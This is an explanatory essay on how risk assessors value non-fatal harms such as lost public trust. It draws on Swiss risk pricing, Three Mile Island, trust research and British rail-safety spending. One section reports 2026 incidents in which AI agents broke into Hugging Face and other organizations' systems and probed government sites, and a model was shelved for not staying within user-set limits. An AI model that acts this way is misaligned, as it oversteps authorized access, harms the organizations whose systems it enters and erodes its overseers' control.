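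The US Department of Homeland Security's 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment kept its measures separate. One was psychological distress, which analysts calculated from the numbers of people killed, injured and displaced. One death counted as much as five injuries or ten displaced people, with an adjustment for how unfamiliar the event was. Event B has no deaths, injuries or displacement, so it would score zero for distress however upset people were.

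Event A would then be worse than Event B in deaths, distress and economic loss, so it would rank higher without any weights. Keeping the harms separate avoids having to put a price on lost trust, but this is neutral only if one of the measures records lost trust.

### Is an explicit price a good idea?

The best argument for the Swiss price is that people can check it and replace it. Event B is worse than Event A if a year of one adult's lost trust in the courts is valued at more than CHF 343. Class 5 implies CHF 270 and class 6 implies CHF 870. Someone who values that year at CHF 100 can recalculate Event B at CHF 1.05 billion, rank Event A as worse and say exactly where they disagree with the office. It is much harder to disagree this precisely with a committee that says only that it has taken public confidence into account.

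An explicit price also keeps lost confidence in the total, where people are less likely to overlook it than in a written note.

The office publishes its prices, including CHF 8.7 billion for class 6, but keeps the experts' individual estimates private. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether, for example, half the experts wanted class 5 instead.

#### False precision

A total of CHF 8.75 billion looks far more exact than a choice between "isolated" and nationwide demonstrations can justify. The office takes some precautions, such as charting each kind of damage by class instead of exact value. It also warns that its prices can greatly affect the totals and need regular review.

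The imprecision hardly affects the totals for most Swiss scenarios. If experts put a pandemic's loss of confidence in class 6 when it should be class 5, the pandemic's total is wrong by 6% at most. The same mistake more than triples the total for Event B. The price is therefore least reliable for events in which lost confidence is the main harm, even though ranking those events requires it.

#### Double counting

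The description of class 6 includes long strikes, which also reduce economic output, and the office prices lost output separately. The office tells experts where to record the damage for some other overlaps. For example, a drinking water shortage caused by drought counts as a supply interruption, not as damage to ecosystems. The office gives no such rule for strikes, so experts could count part of the same loss twice.

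#### Officials setting the values

Of the 265 experts who worked on the 2025 edition, 68% came from the public sector and 6% from academia. A government office set the price of distrust in government and asked a group of mostly officials to apply it. Officials might exaggerate the harm because distrust makes their work harder, or play it down because distrust reflects badly on them.

The office chose its indicators partly from what the Swiss constitution protects, and it cites the article on the rule of law, among others, as a basis for including confidence. This is a good democratic reason to include confidence, but it doesn't help determine the price.

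Researchers could survey the public, as they did to price a death, and ask households what they would pay each year to halve the chance of a scandal like Event B. Respondents would have to leave out the crime and economic losses that might follow, because other indicators already cover those, and many would find that difficult. Their answers would still be better evidence than a value taken from a table about property.

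A simpler improvement would be to publish each total as a range, calculated with the rating for lost confidence one class lower and one class higher. Event B, rated class 6, would then appear as CHF 2.75 billion to CHF 27 billion, which includes Event A's CHF 3.5 billion.

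## Three Mile Island and the AI agent break-ins of 2026: accidents that kill no one

Switzerland took its price for lost confidence from a table about property damage. Another way to judge the harm is to study what people did after a real accident that killed nobody. The best-known example is the partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. It did little direct harm but had large consequences, and something similar may be true of the 2026 break-ins, in which AI agents broke into other organizations' computer systems.

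### What the 1979 accident cost

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps supplying water to the reactor's steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then failed to close. The control room instruments showed it as closed, so the operators didn't realize that cooling water was escaping. They cut back the emergency water supply, and the core overheated and partly melted.

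Very little radiation escaped at Three Mile Island. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Safety regulators commonly assume that 100,000 millirem adds about a 5% risk of fatal cancer and that smaller doses add proportionally less. On that assumption, the accident would eventually cause about one death among the 2 million, far too few for a study to detect. The NRC reports no detectable health effects. Some epidemiological studies found higher cancer rates nearby and others didn't, and it is hard to prove that the accident caused any difference.

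The Three Mile Island cleanup lasted until 1993 and cost about $1 billion, or roughly $2 billion in today's money. That is less than half of the $4.84 billion for Event A.

The response to Three Mile Island was much larger than the physical harm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission required better equipment, operator retraining and emergency drills, and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) recounts that the accident devastated the company that owned the reactor and increased opposition to nuclear power. After 1979, no American reactor received a construction permit for more than 30 years.

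Much of the decline in American nuclear construction came before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident can't have caused all of it. In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (2011), the energy researchers Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman found that about 40% of the reactor cancellations up to 2010 came before 1979. Utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978 and didn't start again for about 30 years, and they later canceled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978.

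Growth in electricity demand had fallen from about 7% a year to 3% after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Utilities like to keep 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at peak times, and by 1975 they had 35%. Interest rates then reached about 20%, which is ruinous for a project that takes a decade to build. France, Germany and Britain also had delays and rising costs without a comparable accident. Koomey and Hultman conclude that these factors together mattered more than Three Mile Island, though they doubt anyone will ever know the exact shares. In *Three Mile Island*, a later article, Hultman and Koomey (2013) likewise warn against blaming Fukushima, the Japanese nuclear disaster of 2011, for the industry's troubles elsewhere.

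So an assessor can attribute at most 60% of the cancellations to the accident, and probably far fewer. The money that utilities spent on safety afterwards was not all a loss either. The NRC says its new rules made reactors significantly safer, although it is judging its own work. If it is even partly right, some of that spending bought protection against a worse accident.

### Raising the death toll to a power

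Risk analysts had already been looking for a formula that did more than count deaths. Several proposed that the harm to society from an accident that kills N people is N^α. If α is 1, every death counts the same. If α is greater than 1, one large accident is worse than many small ones with the same total number of deaths, which many people find plausible because a large accident can destroy a whole community at once.

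Here is how the formula scores 200 deaths, the number in Event A, with two different powers:

| What happens | Deaths | Score if α = 1.5 | Score if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack kills 200 people | 200 | 2,828 | 40,000 |
| Four attacks kill 50 people each | 200 | 1,414 | 10,000 |
| 200 attacks kill one person each | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| An accident kills nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result depends heavily on the power chosen. With a power of 2, preventing a single attack that kills 200 people is worth as much as preventing 40,000 separate deaths. A government that followed the formula would therefore let 39,999 people die separately to save those 200, which is hard to defend.

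In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), the psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued that no function of the death toll could predict an accident's effect on society, because accidents are also signals of future trouble. They wanted analysts to model the events likely to follow an accident instead. The bottom row of the table shows the problem with relying on the death toll, since Three Mile Island and Event B both score zero whatever the power.

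Their alternative is much harder to use, because forecasting how voters, regulators and investors would react to a dam's collapse takes a great deal of guesswork, while anyone can apply N^α to a proposed dam in a minute. The formula may still be good enough for comparing two dams, where the reactions would be similar, but it can't compare a hospital attack with a court scandal, however much extra weight the public would give to some kinds of death.

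### News about future accidents

Signal value is what people infer from an accident about how dangerous or badly managed a technology is, beyond the damage the accident did. Kasperson and colleagues write that a train wreck that kills many people may cause little disturbance outside the victims' families, because people think they understand trains. But a small mishap in a reactor or a genetics laboratory may alarm a whole country if people take it to mean that nobody has the technology under control. Other events with high signal value include waste leaking from a dump, which suggests its managers have lost control of it, and an official resigning on grounds of conscience, which suggests a cover-up.

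Signal value is easy to confuse with harm. Suppose experts think Event A has a 1% chance of happening in a given year, then raise their estimate to 3% after an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers without hurting anyone. Their estimate of the expected loss from Event A rises from about $48 million a year to $145 million. The extra $97 million is danger that existed before the break-in and that the experts had underestimated, not danger the break-in created.

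The $97 million therefore belongs in the estimate for Event A. An assessor who also adds it to the severity of the break-in counts it twice. The warning may leave the country better off. If the hospitals respond with safeguards that bring the chance back down from 3% to 2%, they save $48 million a year in expected losses.

The harm from the break-in includes losses caused by how people respond to it, such as giving up something useful. This part of the harm is hard to predict.

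### How the response grows

Kasperson and colleagues called their two-stage account the "social amplification of risk". First, scientists, journalists, campaigners, officials and friends pass on information about an event, each emphasizing some parts and playing down or omitting others. Then people and institutions act on what they have heard, by selling their houses, suing or demanding new laws. Other people then react to the effects of those actions.

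During the Three Mile Island accident, reports that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days frightened people around the world. Operators in many countries then shut down and restarted their plants more often for safety checks, which may have added to the danger because shutting down and restarting are the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

The response can also harm people who did nothing wrong. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, regardless of who had made it. A rival's accident could hurt a careful AI company in the same way.

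People can also play down a danger. Kasperson and colleagues give the examples of smoking, driving without a seat belt, and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Few people worry about these dangers, even though they kill many. If AI did its damage as steadily and undramatically as radon, a ranking based on public alarm would miss it.

A related study, *Social amplification of risk*, examined 128 hazard events and concluded that these social processes substantially shape an event's economic and social impact. That finding supports the basic idea but doesn't let anyone predict which accident will cause an uproar. Kasperson and colleagues admitted that their framework was only "fledgling". They also denied that a "true" risk exists apart from what society makes of it, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the public underestimates radon, because underestimating a risk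 requires a correct estimate to fall short of.

### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that people lose trust quickly and take years to regain it. If so, even a brief accident could do serious harm. He and his colleagues asked people how much each of 45 invented news items about a nuclear plant, such as reports of good or poor record keeping, would change their trust in the plant's managers.

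Eiser and White (2006) reanalyzed the data in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* and found that bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points, while good news raised it by 3.07, on a scale running to 7 in each direction.

But many people already disliked nuclear power, so they may have found the bad news easier to believe. Eiser and White tested this by telling some participants that similar events had happened in the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. For those participants, good news had the larger effect. In *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People with firm views interpreted the news to fit those views, while undecided people still reacted more strongly to bad news.

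These experiments measured how much a news item changed trust, not how long the change lasted. Polls taken over several years are better evidence of how long it lasts. British trust in the people who managed biotechnology risks fell between 1996 and 1999, during a run of bad publicity, but *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* reports that it rose sharply between 1999 and 2002.

In Event B, trust stays down for five years. If the two million adults instead recovered that quickly, regaining their trust at a steady rate over three years, the country would lose 3 million person-years of trust rather than 10 million. Event B would then be worse than Event A only if a year of one adult's lost trust were worth more than about $1,600, up from $479.

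Courts could also speed the recovery by requiring experts to check every disputed recording. Eiser and White found that good policies raised trust in a nuclear plant more than single pieces of good news did (3.64 points against 2.50), so such a rule would probably help more than a story about one judge who caught a fake.

### The break-ins of 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that the attack was probably carried out by its own agents, AI systems that perform tasks with little supervision, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026). At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during tests. Other disclosures involved the probing of US government sites and access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's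 public health insurance scheme.

No deaths were reported, and the known direct damage was limited. In Anthropic's case, malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Harm on this scale is far below the American legal thresholds for deaths and property damage, and its N^α score is zero.

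The companies treated the break-ins as serious. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training. In September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within the limits its users had set, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

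Politicians reacted too. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), and in October the New York City Council held a hearing on the risks of AI. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating the large AI companies, but Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so the breach can't have prompted it.

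The Hugging Face breach was an alarming signal because Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI had found that its agents were responsible. People could reasonably conclude that a leading AI company didn't know what its own systems were doing.

#### Polls before and after

The effect on public trust is harder to establish, because public opinion of AI was already worsening. The Pew Research Center found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 52% in 2023, according to IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal*. A Quinnipiac University poll taken before the break-ins found that 55% said AI did more harm than good in daily life, up from 44% in April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.

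Trust in the companies was also low. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) describes a survey of 1,566 registered voters in early May. When asked which of eight technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none or were unsure.

After the break-ins, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of respondents said so. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that a Pew poll had also shown scepticism about AI crossing "a symbolic threshold for the first time". But attitudes to AI have been worsening for five years, so scepticism will keep reaching new highs with or without an accident. Similarly, utilities were already cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island.

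The 64% can't be compared with the earlier 55% or 59% either, because the pollsters asked different questions. A pollster would need to have asked the same question in early July and again in August to isolate the effect of the break-ins. The evidence that the break-ins changed what companies and politicians did is much stronger than the evidence that they changed public opinion.

### When the public is wrong

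Public alarm may be mistaken, so counting it as part of an accident's severity is a problem. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people with strong feelings about a danger focus on how bad it would be and neglect how unlikely it is. An assessor who counts their reaction ranks an event higher because people have misjudged it, and money then goes to preventing frightening accidents instead of deadly ones.

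It also gives people a reason to spread fear. Timur Kuran and Sunstein, in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), describe activists who publicize vivid cases to push a danger up the political agenda. An AI company could publicize a rival's accidents in the same way.

But mistaken fear can kill people. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is much more dangerous per mile. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004) that the switch caused about 350 extra road deaths in the last three months of the year, more than the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes. Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon put the total at up to 2,300 in *Driving Fatalities After 9/11* (2009).

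The gap between these figures shows how uncertain such estimates are, and researchers also dispute the cause. *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* (Su et al., 2009) found that the increase was concentrated in the Northeast, near the attacks, and linked it to impaired driving by people under stress. Even so, 350 deaths come to about $5 billion at the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, slightly more than the total for Event A.

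Japan's response to Fukushima may have been deadlier. The country shut down all its nuclear plants and burned more imported fuel, which raised electricity prices, so people heated their homes less. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that this caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014 in just 21 cities, which have 28% of the population. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) finds extra deaths on very hot days as well, because the government had urged people to use less air conditioning. By comparison, the Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident.

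The shutdown was partly justified. The plant's owner had failed to prepare for a tsunami of that size, so it made sense to check the other plants. The government could also have subsidized heating while they were closed. But whether or not the policy was wise, an assessor who left out the people who died of cold would understate the harm a nuclear accident can do to a country.

Sunstein agrees that fear is a real harm and leads to other harms. He thinks governments should reduce even unjustified fear when the benefits of doing so exceed the costs. This answers much of the objection, because a government can count the harm a fear does without acting as if the fear were correct. If Americans overestimate the danger of flying, the government can count the extra road deaths from people driving instead, and respond by publishing accident rates rather than closing airports.

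The same applies to Event A. Suppose 100,000 people put off hospital treatment after the cyberattack, and one in 1,000 of them dies as a result. That adds 100 deaths, valued at $1.42 billion, even if the hospitals were safe again within a week. A health ministry that expected this could prepare to tell patients quickly which hospitals were working.

The incentive to spread fear remains. An assessor could reduce it by counting only the reaction likely after officials had given people accurate information, which would exclude some of the fear that campaigners or rivals had stirred up. But this works only if people believe the officials, and after an accident they may not believe any of them.

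### Deserved distrust and overreaction

Someone also has to decide which fears are mistaken, and experts are not always the right people to ask. Koomey and Hultman point out that before 1979 the nuclear industry had assured Americans that an accident like Three Mile Island couldn't happen. People who trusted the industry less afterwards had learned that its assurances could be wrong, but those who thought the accident had poisoned thousands were mistaken. Both groups probably opposed new reactors, so a poll on nuclear power would have counted them together.

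The distrust in Event B is also partly justified and partly an overreaction. Suppose someone who knew how many cases involved forgeries would think a 12-point fall in trust was justified. The other 8 points come from people who now believe nearly every verdict is suspect. Over five years, that makes 6 million person-years of justified distrust and 4 million of overreaction.

The deserved part of the loss carries information, and the country would be worse off without it. If a government used advertising to win back those 12 points without fixing the courts, more people would rely on verdicts they had good reason to doubt.

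Distrust can do serious harm even when it is deserved. The woman with threatening voicemails may be right that a court couldn't tell whether they are real, but she is still in danger if she doesn't go to the police. The assessor should count that harm and attribute it to the courts' failure to check evidence, since better checks would prevent it. If she has overestimated how often courts get it wrong, the harm to her is the same, but accurate information might be enough to change her mind.

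The responses to the AI break-ins can be divided the same way. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because its own tests had found a fault, so the delay was not a panicked reaction. But a hospital would be overreacting if it stopped using a reliable AI tool for reading scans just because another company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. If patients then died because doctors missed tumours that the tool would have found, those deaths would be part of the harm caused by the break-ins.

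## British railway safety: should shocking deaths count for more?

Public alarm after an accident can itself cause harm, as it did when Americans drove instead of flying after September 11. A regulator who expects such alarm must decide whether to spend more per life saved on preventing the accident than on preventing deaths that cause no alarm. British officials faced this decision after two train crashes.

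On October 5, 1999, a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and hit an express train head-on. The crash killed 31 people and injured more than 400. Equipment that stops a train when its driver misses a signal could prevent crashes of this kind, and Britain had a cheaper and a dearer version to consider. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff, in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* (2006), gives the costs of both. The last two columns follow from dividing the total cost by the cost per life:

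| System | Total cost | Cost per life saved | Lives saved | Lives saved if each cost £1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train protection and warning system | £585 million | £5 million to £20 million | 29 to 117 | 585 |
| Automatic train protection | £3.6 billion | Nearly £100 million | About 36 | 3,600 |

The £1 million is roughly the standard British "value of preventing a fatality", also called the value of a statistical life, at 2001 prices. The railways installed the cheaper system, although it cost at least five times the standard value per life saved. The more expensive system would have cost nearly 100 times the standard value per life saved, and by 2006 most of its supporters were defending it for its commercial benefits rather than for safety.

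Meanwhile, about 3,500 people a year were dying on British roads, compared with about six passengers a year in railway accidents. By Wolff's account, spending the same money on road safety might have prevented about ten times as many deaths.

The standard value was partly a policy choice. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes how researchers in 1982 asked a national sample what they would pay for a safer coach or car. The median answers implied a value of about £800,000 per life, or close to £1 million at 1987 prices. The Department of Transport chose £500,000 at 1987 prices, partly because a higher figure would have upset the balance between saving lives and saving travel time. The answers were also unreliable, as over a third of those willing to pay anything offered the same amount for a large reduction in risk as for a small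 one.

Doubling the standard value would still leave both rail systems looking expensive. It would also justify more spending on roads, so it doesn't support putting railways first.

### The disruption after Hatfield

On October 17, 2000, a rail shattered under a high-speed train at Hatfield, north of London, and the derailment killed four people. The industry imposed speed restrictions across the network while it checked for similar faults. Trains became so unreliable that the timetable was practically useless, and frustrated passengers drove instead. Wolff cites an estimate that this led to up to five extra road deaths in the first month, one more than the crash caused.

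Wolff took the estimate from Cass Sunstein, who gave no source for it and blamed individuals for overreacting to a small risk. Wolff thinks the extreme caution came from the industry, and that passengers behaved sensibly given that the trains weren't running properly. The distinction affects what a government should do, because better information might help a frightened passenger, but one whose train has been cancelled needs the industry to inspect its track with less disruption.

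Wolff also suggests, a little mischievously, that the country might have been better off with no speed restrictions and another crash like Hatfield every second month, which would mean two deaths a month instead of five. But the estimate of five deaths covers only one month, and nobody knows how many other cracked rails would have broken under trains running at full speed.

### "Societal concerns"

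These crashes differed from road accidents in raising what the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulated railway safety at the time, called "societal concerns". HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) defined these as threats that could have adverse repercussions for the institutions responsible for protecting people, such as Parliament or the government of the day, and gave nuclear power, railway travel and genetic modification as examples. An accident that kills many people at once is one source of such concern. According to Brightmine's *R2P2*, a summary for employers, HSE held that such an accident can undermine confidence in those institutions however unlikely it was.

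So HSE recognized lost trust as a reason to take a hazard more seriously, but its definition doesn't separate harm to the public from harm to politicians. If a minister resigns because she ignored warnings about a signal, that is an adverse repercussion for the government of the day, but it may be good for passengers. HSE conceded in *Understanding and responding to societal concerns* that the term was "nebulous".

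In practice, the railways dealt with societal concern by assigning a higher monetary value to each death. In Hansard (2002), the record of British parliamentary proceedings, a minister gave the figures. HSE had valued each death at £2.65 million when it assessed the cheaper protection system, more than double the standard figure. The industry body Railway Safety was using £3.46 million, at later prices, for accidents with several deaths or for risks close to intolerable. HSE stopped encouraging the higher value after research into what people would pay and expert evidence to the Ladbroke Grove inquiry.

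Even £2.65 million would not have justified a system that cost at least £5 million per life. A more basic problem with using the premium to count lost trust is that it multiplies deaths. Event B causes no deaths, so its premium is zero however many people stop trusting the courts, just as its score was zero when analysts raised the death toll to a power.

### Fear, blame and shame

Wolff had studied the same puzzle earlier for the rail industry, in RSSB's project *Railway safety and the ethics of the tolerability of risk*, which ended in 2002. The project examined why the public thought railways safe but appeared to want large sums spent on making them safer. His 2006 paper develops ideas he first sketched in his report for it.

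Wolff starts with what he calls the irrationality argument, that spending on train protection is irrational because the money would save more lives elsewhere. He accepts the premise, but replies that the conclusion follows only if safety policy aims solely to reduce deaths. If people also want other things from it, a policy that saves fewer lives may still be a sensible way to get them. He then describes three things they might want.

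Fear is unpleasant, and it may spoil more of people's lives than the danger does. It can also be out of proportion to the danger. When researchers asked about 1,000 people how many passengers die in British railway accidents each year, the average guess, leaving out extreme answers, was 99. Wolff doubts that telling people the true figure, six, would calm them, because they distrust nearly everyone who might tell them. He suggests that an almost useless safety device could be the cheapest way to reassure them.

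*Blame.* Wolff wants risk analysts to consider a hazard's cause as well as its severity and likelihood. Suppose one train derails because of poor track maintenance and another because a car bursts a tyre and skids onto the line. Even if the two accidents are equally deadly and likely, people will blame the railway much more for the first, and may care more about preventing it. Wolff ranks culpable behaviour from incompetence through negligence and recklessness to malice, and points out that governments probably already spend more than £1 million per life on stopping murderers and terrorists.

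After a crash, some people feel ashamed to live in a country where such a thing can happen. They identify with the railway or with the government that regulates it, so they can feel this way even if they aren't afraid of trains and did nothing wrong. Managers feel a similar shame, which Wolff calls "not on my watch". An organization may spend heavily to prevent a death in its own area, even if the money would do more good elsewhere.

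Wolff presents this as a description of how people think about risk and takes no view on whether governments should follow that thinking.

#### Which of them could justify spending more?

Fear has the clearest claim to count, because it harms the people who feel it, but it should be counted separately from deaths. If the more expensive protection system would have saved 36 lives, they were worth £36 million at the standard rate. Other benefits would have to justify the remaining £3.56 billion, or about £59 for each of 60 million people. For the cheaper system, the figure is only £8 or £9 each. The average person would plausibly pay £9 once for greater peace of mind on trains, but £59 is much harder to believe, since many people rarely travel by train.

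Blame is a good reason to fix negligent maintenance, but it doesn't follow that each death avoided is worth more. Someone killed when a rail shatters loses the same thing as someone killed when a car hits the train. Fines can also express public blame without taking resources from road safety, as they did when a court fined companies responsible for the track at Hatfield.

Malice may be different. Wolff suggests that arsonists trouble people partly because nobody can predict what they will do. He compares them to killer sharks in shallow water, which we want gone even though we don't hold them morally responsible. The AI system in Event A is more like the shark, at least until someone shows that its developer or the hospitals were negligent. Unpredictability is a reason to prepare for a wider range of attacks and to assign more probability to the worst ones, but it doesn't make each of the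 200 deaths worse.

Shame is the weakest of the three. A company that spends its own money to protect its reputation harms few people, but a public regulator that protects its reputation is spending money meant for everyone's safety. A citizen's shame is more respectable, because the state acts in her name. Event B could cause a great deal of this shame, and someone who thinks it matters could list it separately so that it counts even though nobody died.

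### What people choose when researchers ask

Surveys can test whether the public gives more weight to shocking deaths by asking people to trade one kind of death for another. *Public perceptions of risk and preference-based values of safety* (Chilton, Covey and colleagues, 2002) reports two such studies in Britain, which compared deaths on railways, in house fires and in fires in public places with deaths on the road. In "matching" questions, respondents said how many deaths prevented in one setting would be as good as a given number prevented in another. People's feelings about each hazard affected their priorities, but the trade-offs they made between deaths varied considerably less than the values officials were using.

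British researchers have also asked whether preventing a death is worth more in an accident with many victims than in an accident with one. They found no significant premium, whether they interviewed people face to face or online. This is hard to reconcile with Railway Safety's figure of £3.46 million, which applied specifically to accidents with several deaths.

American evidence is more favourable to a premium, although its size depends on which deaths are compared. The economist Kip Viscusi asked a nationally representative sample to choose between preventing deaths from terrorism or natural disasters and preventing deaths in traffic. Vanderbilt Law School's *Study by W. Kip Viscusi looks at values assigned to fatalities* reports that respondents valued preventing a terrorism death almost twice as highly as preventing a natural disaster death, but about the same as preventing a traffic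 death.

A regulator would double the value of a terrorism death if the baseline were disaster deaths, but add nothing if it were traffic deaths. Viscusi's respondents faced more danger from traffic themselves, so self-interest may have raised the traffic figure and hidden a premium for terrorism. They may also have given disaster deaths a lower value. One of Viscusi's explanations is that people who live in dangerous places, and expect to be compensated, are seen as partly responsible for the risk. *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks* (Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues, 2010) started from a value of $6.5 million per workplace death and suggested that dread and lack of control might double that value for terrorism.

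#### Deaths that AI causes

The closest evidence on AI comes from self-driving cars. In *Death by automation* (Huang, van Cranenburgh and Chorus, 2020), 412 people in and around The Hague and Delft chose between transport policies for 2045. Each policy came with a saving in travel time and a number of deaths from ordinary cars, from technical failures in automated cars and from malicious acts such as hacking. An earlier Dutch experiment had found that people gave a death from a software bug about four times the weight of a death from an ordinary car, and a death from hacking 5.5 times. Huang and colleagues also found that people gave such deaths extra weight, but considerably less than public debate had suggested.

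They then tested where the extra weight came from. One group saw the real figures for the time, 600 deaths a year from ordinary cars and none from automated ones. The other group saw invented expert forecasts in which automated cars already killed people every year. The comparison suggested that part of the extra weight arises because the current number is zero, so each new death stands out. If that is right, people will care less about each death as more happen, and this part of the extra weight looks more like a reaction to novelty than a settled view about what makes a death bad.

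The result may also depend on how researchers ask. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko (2021), in *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?*, found an aversion to AI when they asked people directly, but not when they inferred preferences indirectly. *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?* (2026) covered 1,032 South Koreans' views on safety, liability and moral programming in automated cars, but not how they would trade deaths caused by AI against other deaths.

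No published survey seems to have asked people to weigh deaths in an AI catastrophe against other deaths, let alone against lost trust in courts. If the fourfold weight from the earlier Dutch experiment applied to Event A, its 200 deaths would count as $11.36 billion and the whole event as $13.36 billion. A year of one adult's lost trust would then have to be valued at more than $1,331, up from $479, for Event B to be worse. But people who give extra weight to the hospital deaths may do so partly because the attack would shake their confidence in hospitals. An assessor who also added lost trust to Event A's total would then count that lost confidence twice.

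### What a premium costs in lives

The strongest objection to a premium is that more people die because of it. Suppose a government has £100 million to spend on safety, and road improvements would save one life for every £1 million. Spending the money on roads would save 100 lives. If the government values railway deaths at HSE's old figure of £2.65 million, it may instead approve rail schemes that cost that much per life saved. The same money would then save only 38 lives, and 62 more people would die.

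If a budget would save *N* lives at the standard price, then spending it all at *k* times that price means *N*(1 − 1/*k*) more people die. At twice the standard price, half the lives the budget could have saved are lost, and at four times, three quarters are. These people are just as real as the ones saved, even though nobody can name them and few newspapers will report their deaths as a scandal.

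The same thing can happen without a safety budget. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* argues that people die when an unreasonable safety standard slows the adoption of self-driving cars. A regulator who gave deaths from software four times the usual weight would let human drivers kill 399 people to avoid 100 deaths from software.

The calculation is right, but it assumes that money can be moved from rail safety to other ways of saving lives. Wolff points out that a rail regulator can't tell train companies to give their safety budget to the health service. If the government had cancelled train protection, some of the £585 million might have gone to shareholders or lower fares, without saving anyone. This is a better defence of the regulator than of the government, which can set taxes, subsidies and safety rules for roads and railways together. If train companies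 recover the cost of safety through higher fares, some passengers will switch to driving, which is more dangerous.

#### The reply from democratic accountability

Voters pay for public safety, so perhaps they are entitled to decide which deaths to prevent first. The usual answer is that voters have their facts wrong. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, in *Priorities for Preventive Action*, tested this by asking 3,000 Americans to compare 100 life-threatening risks, two at a time. Their ordering of the risks by deaths was quite accurate, with a correlation of 0.82 with the true figures. (The British respondents who guessed 99 railway deaths were badly wrong about the number, but someone can get the numbers wrong and still know that roads kill more people than trains.)

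Knowing which risks were deadlier had little effect on people's priorities. Friedman's respondents put terrorism third on the list of risks the government should deal with, although they ranked it only 51st for deaths, about level with bicycle accidents and tornadoes. Terrorism stood out to them as unfair to its victims and as something the government had a special duty to prevent. They ranked only child abuse as more unfair and only nuclear war as more clearly the government's job. The pattern held across political parties and levels of education.

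This is good evidence that a premium need not come from ignorance, and a government would be wrong to dismiss it as panic. But people can rank terrorism above bicycle accidents without being willing to accept 62 extra deaths to act on that ranking. Friedman also acknowledges that people may offer these judgments to justify policies they support for other reasons. When Chilton and colleagues had people say how many deaths of one kind were equivalent to a given number of another, they found little of the supposed premium. Democratic accountability therefore supports a premium only if voters still want it once they know how many more people would die, and the British evidence suggests they would want a small one.

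It is also unclear whose views should count. HSE's *Taking account of societal concerns about risk* describes the public as groups whose concerns often conflict. Rail commuters may want automatic train protection while parents on a dangerous road want a crossing. Television coverage of a rail crash gives the commuters an advantage regardless of how many people agree with them.

#### The reply from culpability

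The other reply is that it matters who causes a death. A railway takes the passenger's money, controls the track and decides when to inspect it, while the passenger can do nothing to protect herself. So the railway owes her more protection than it owes someone facing a danger it didn't create. This explains why the railway should repair a cracked rail even if the same money would save more lives in a malaria clinic.

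The argument from culpability doesn't show that railways should come before roads in a government's budget. Many road deaths are culpable too, because somebody was drunk, speeding or looking at a phone, and a pedestrian killed by a drunk driver was as helpless as any passenger at Ladbroke Grove. If culpable deaths deserve a premium, many road deaths qualify, which removes most of the case for spending more per life on trains.

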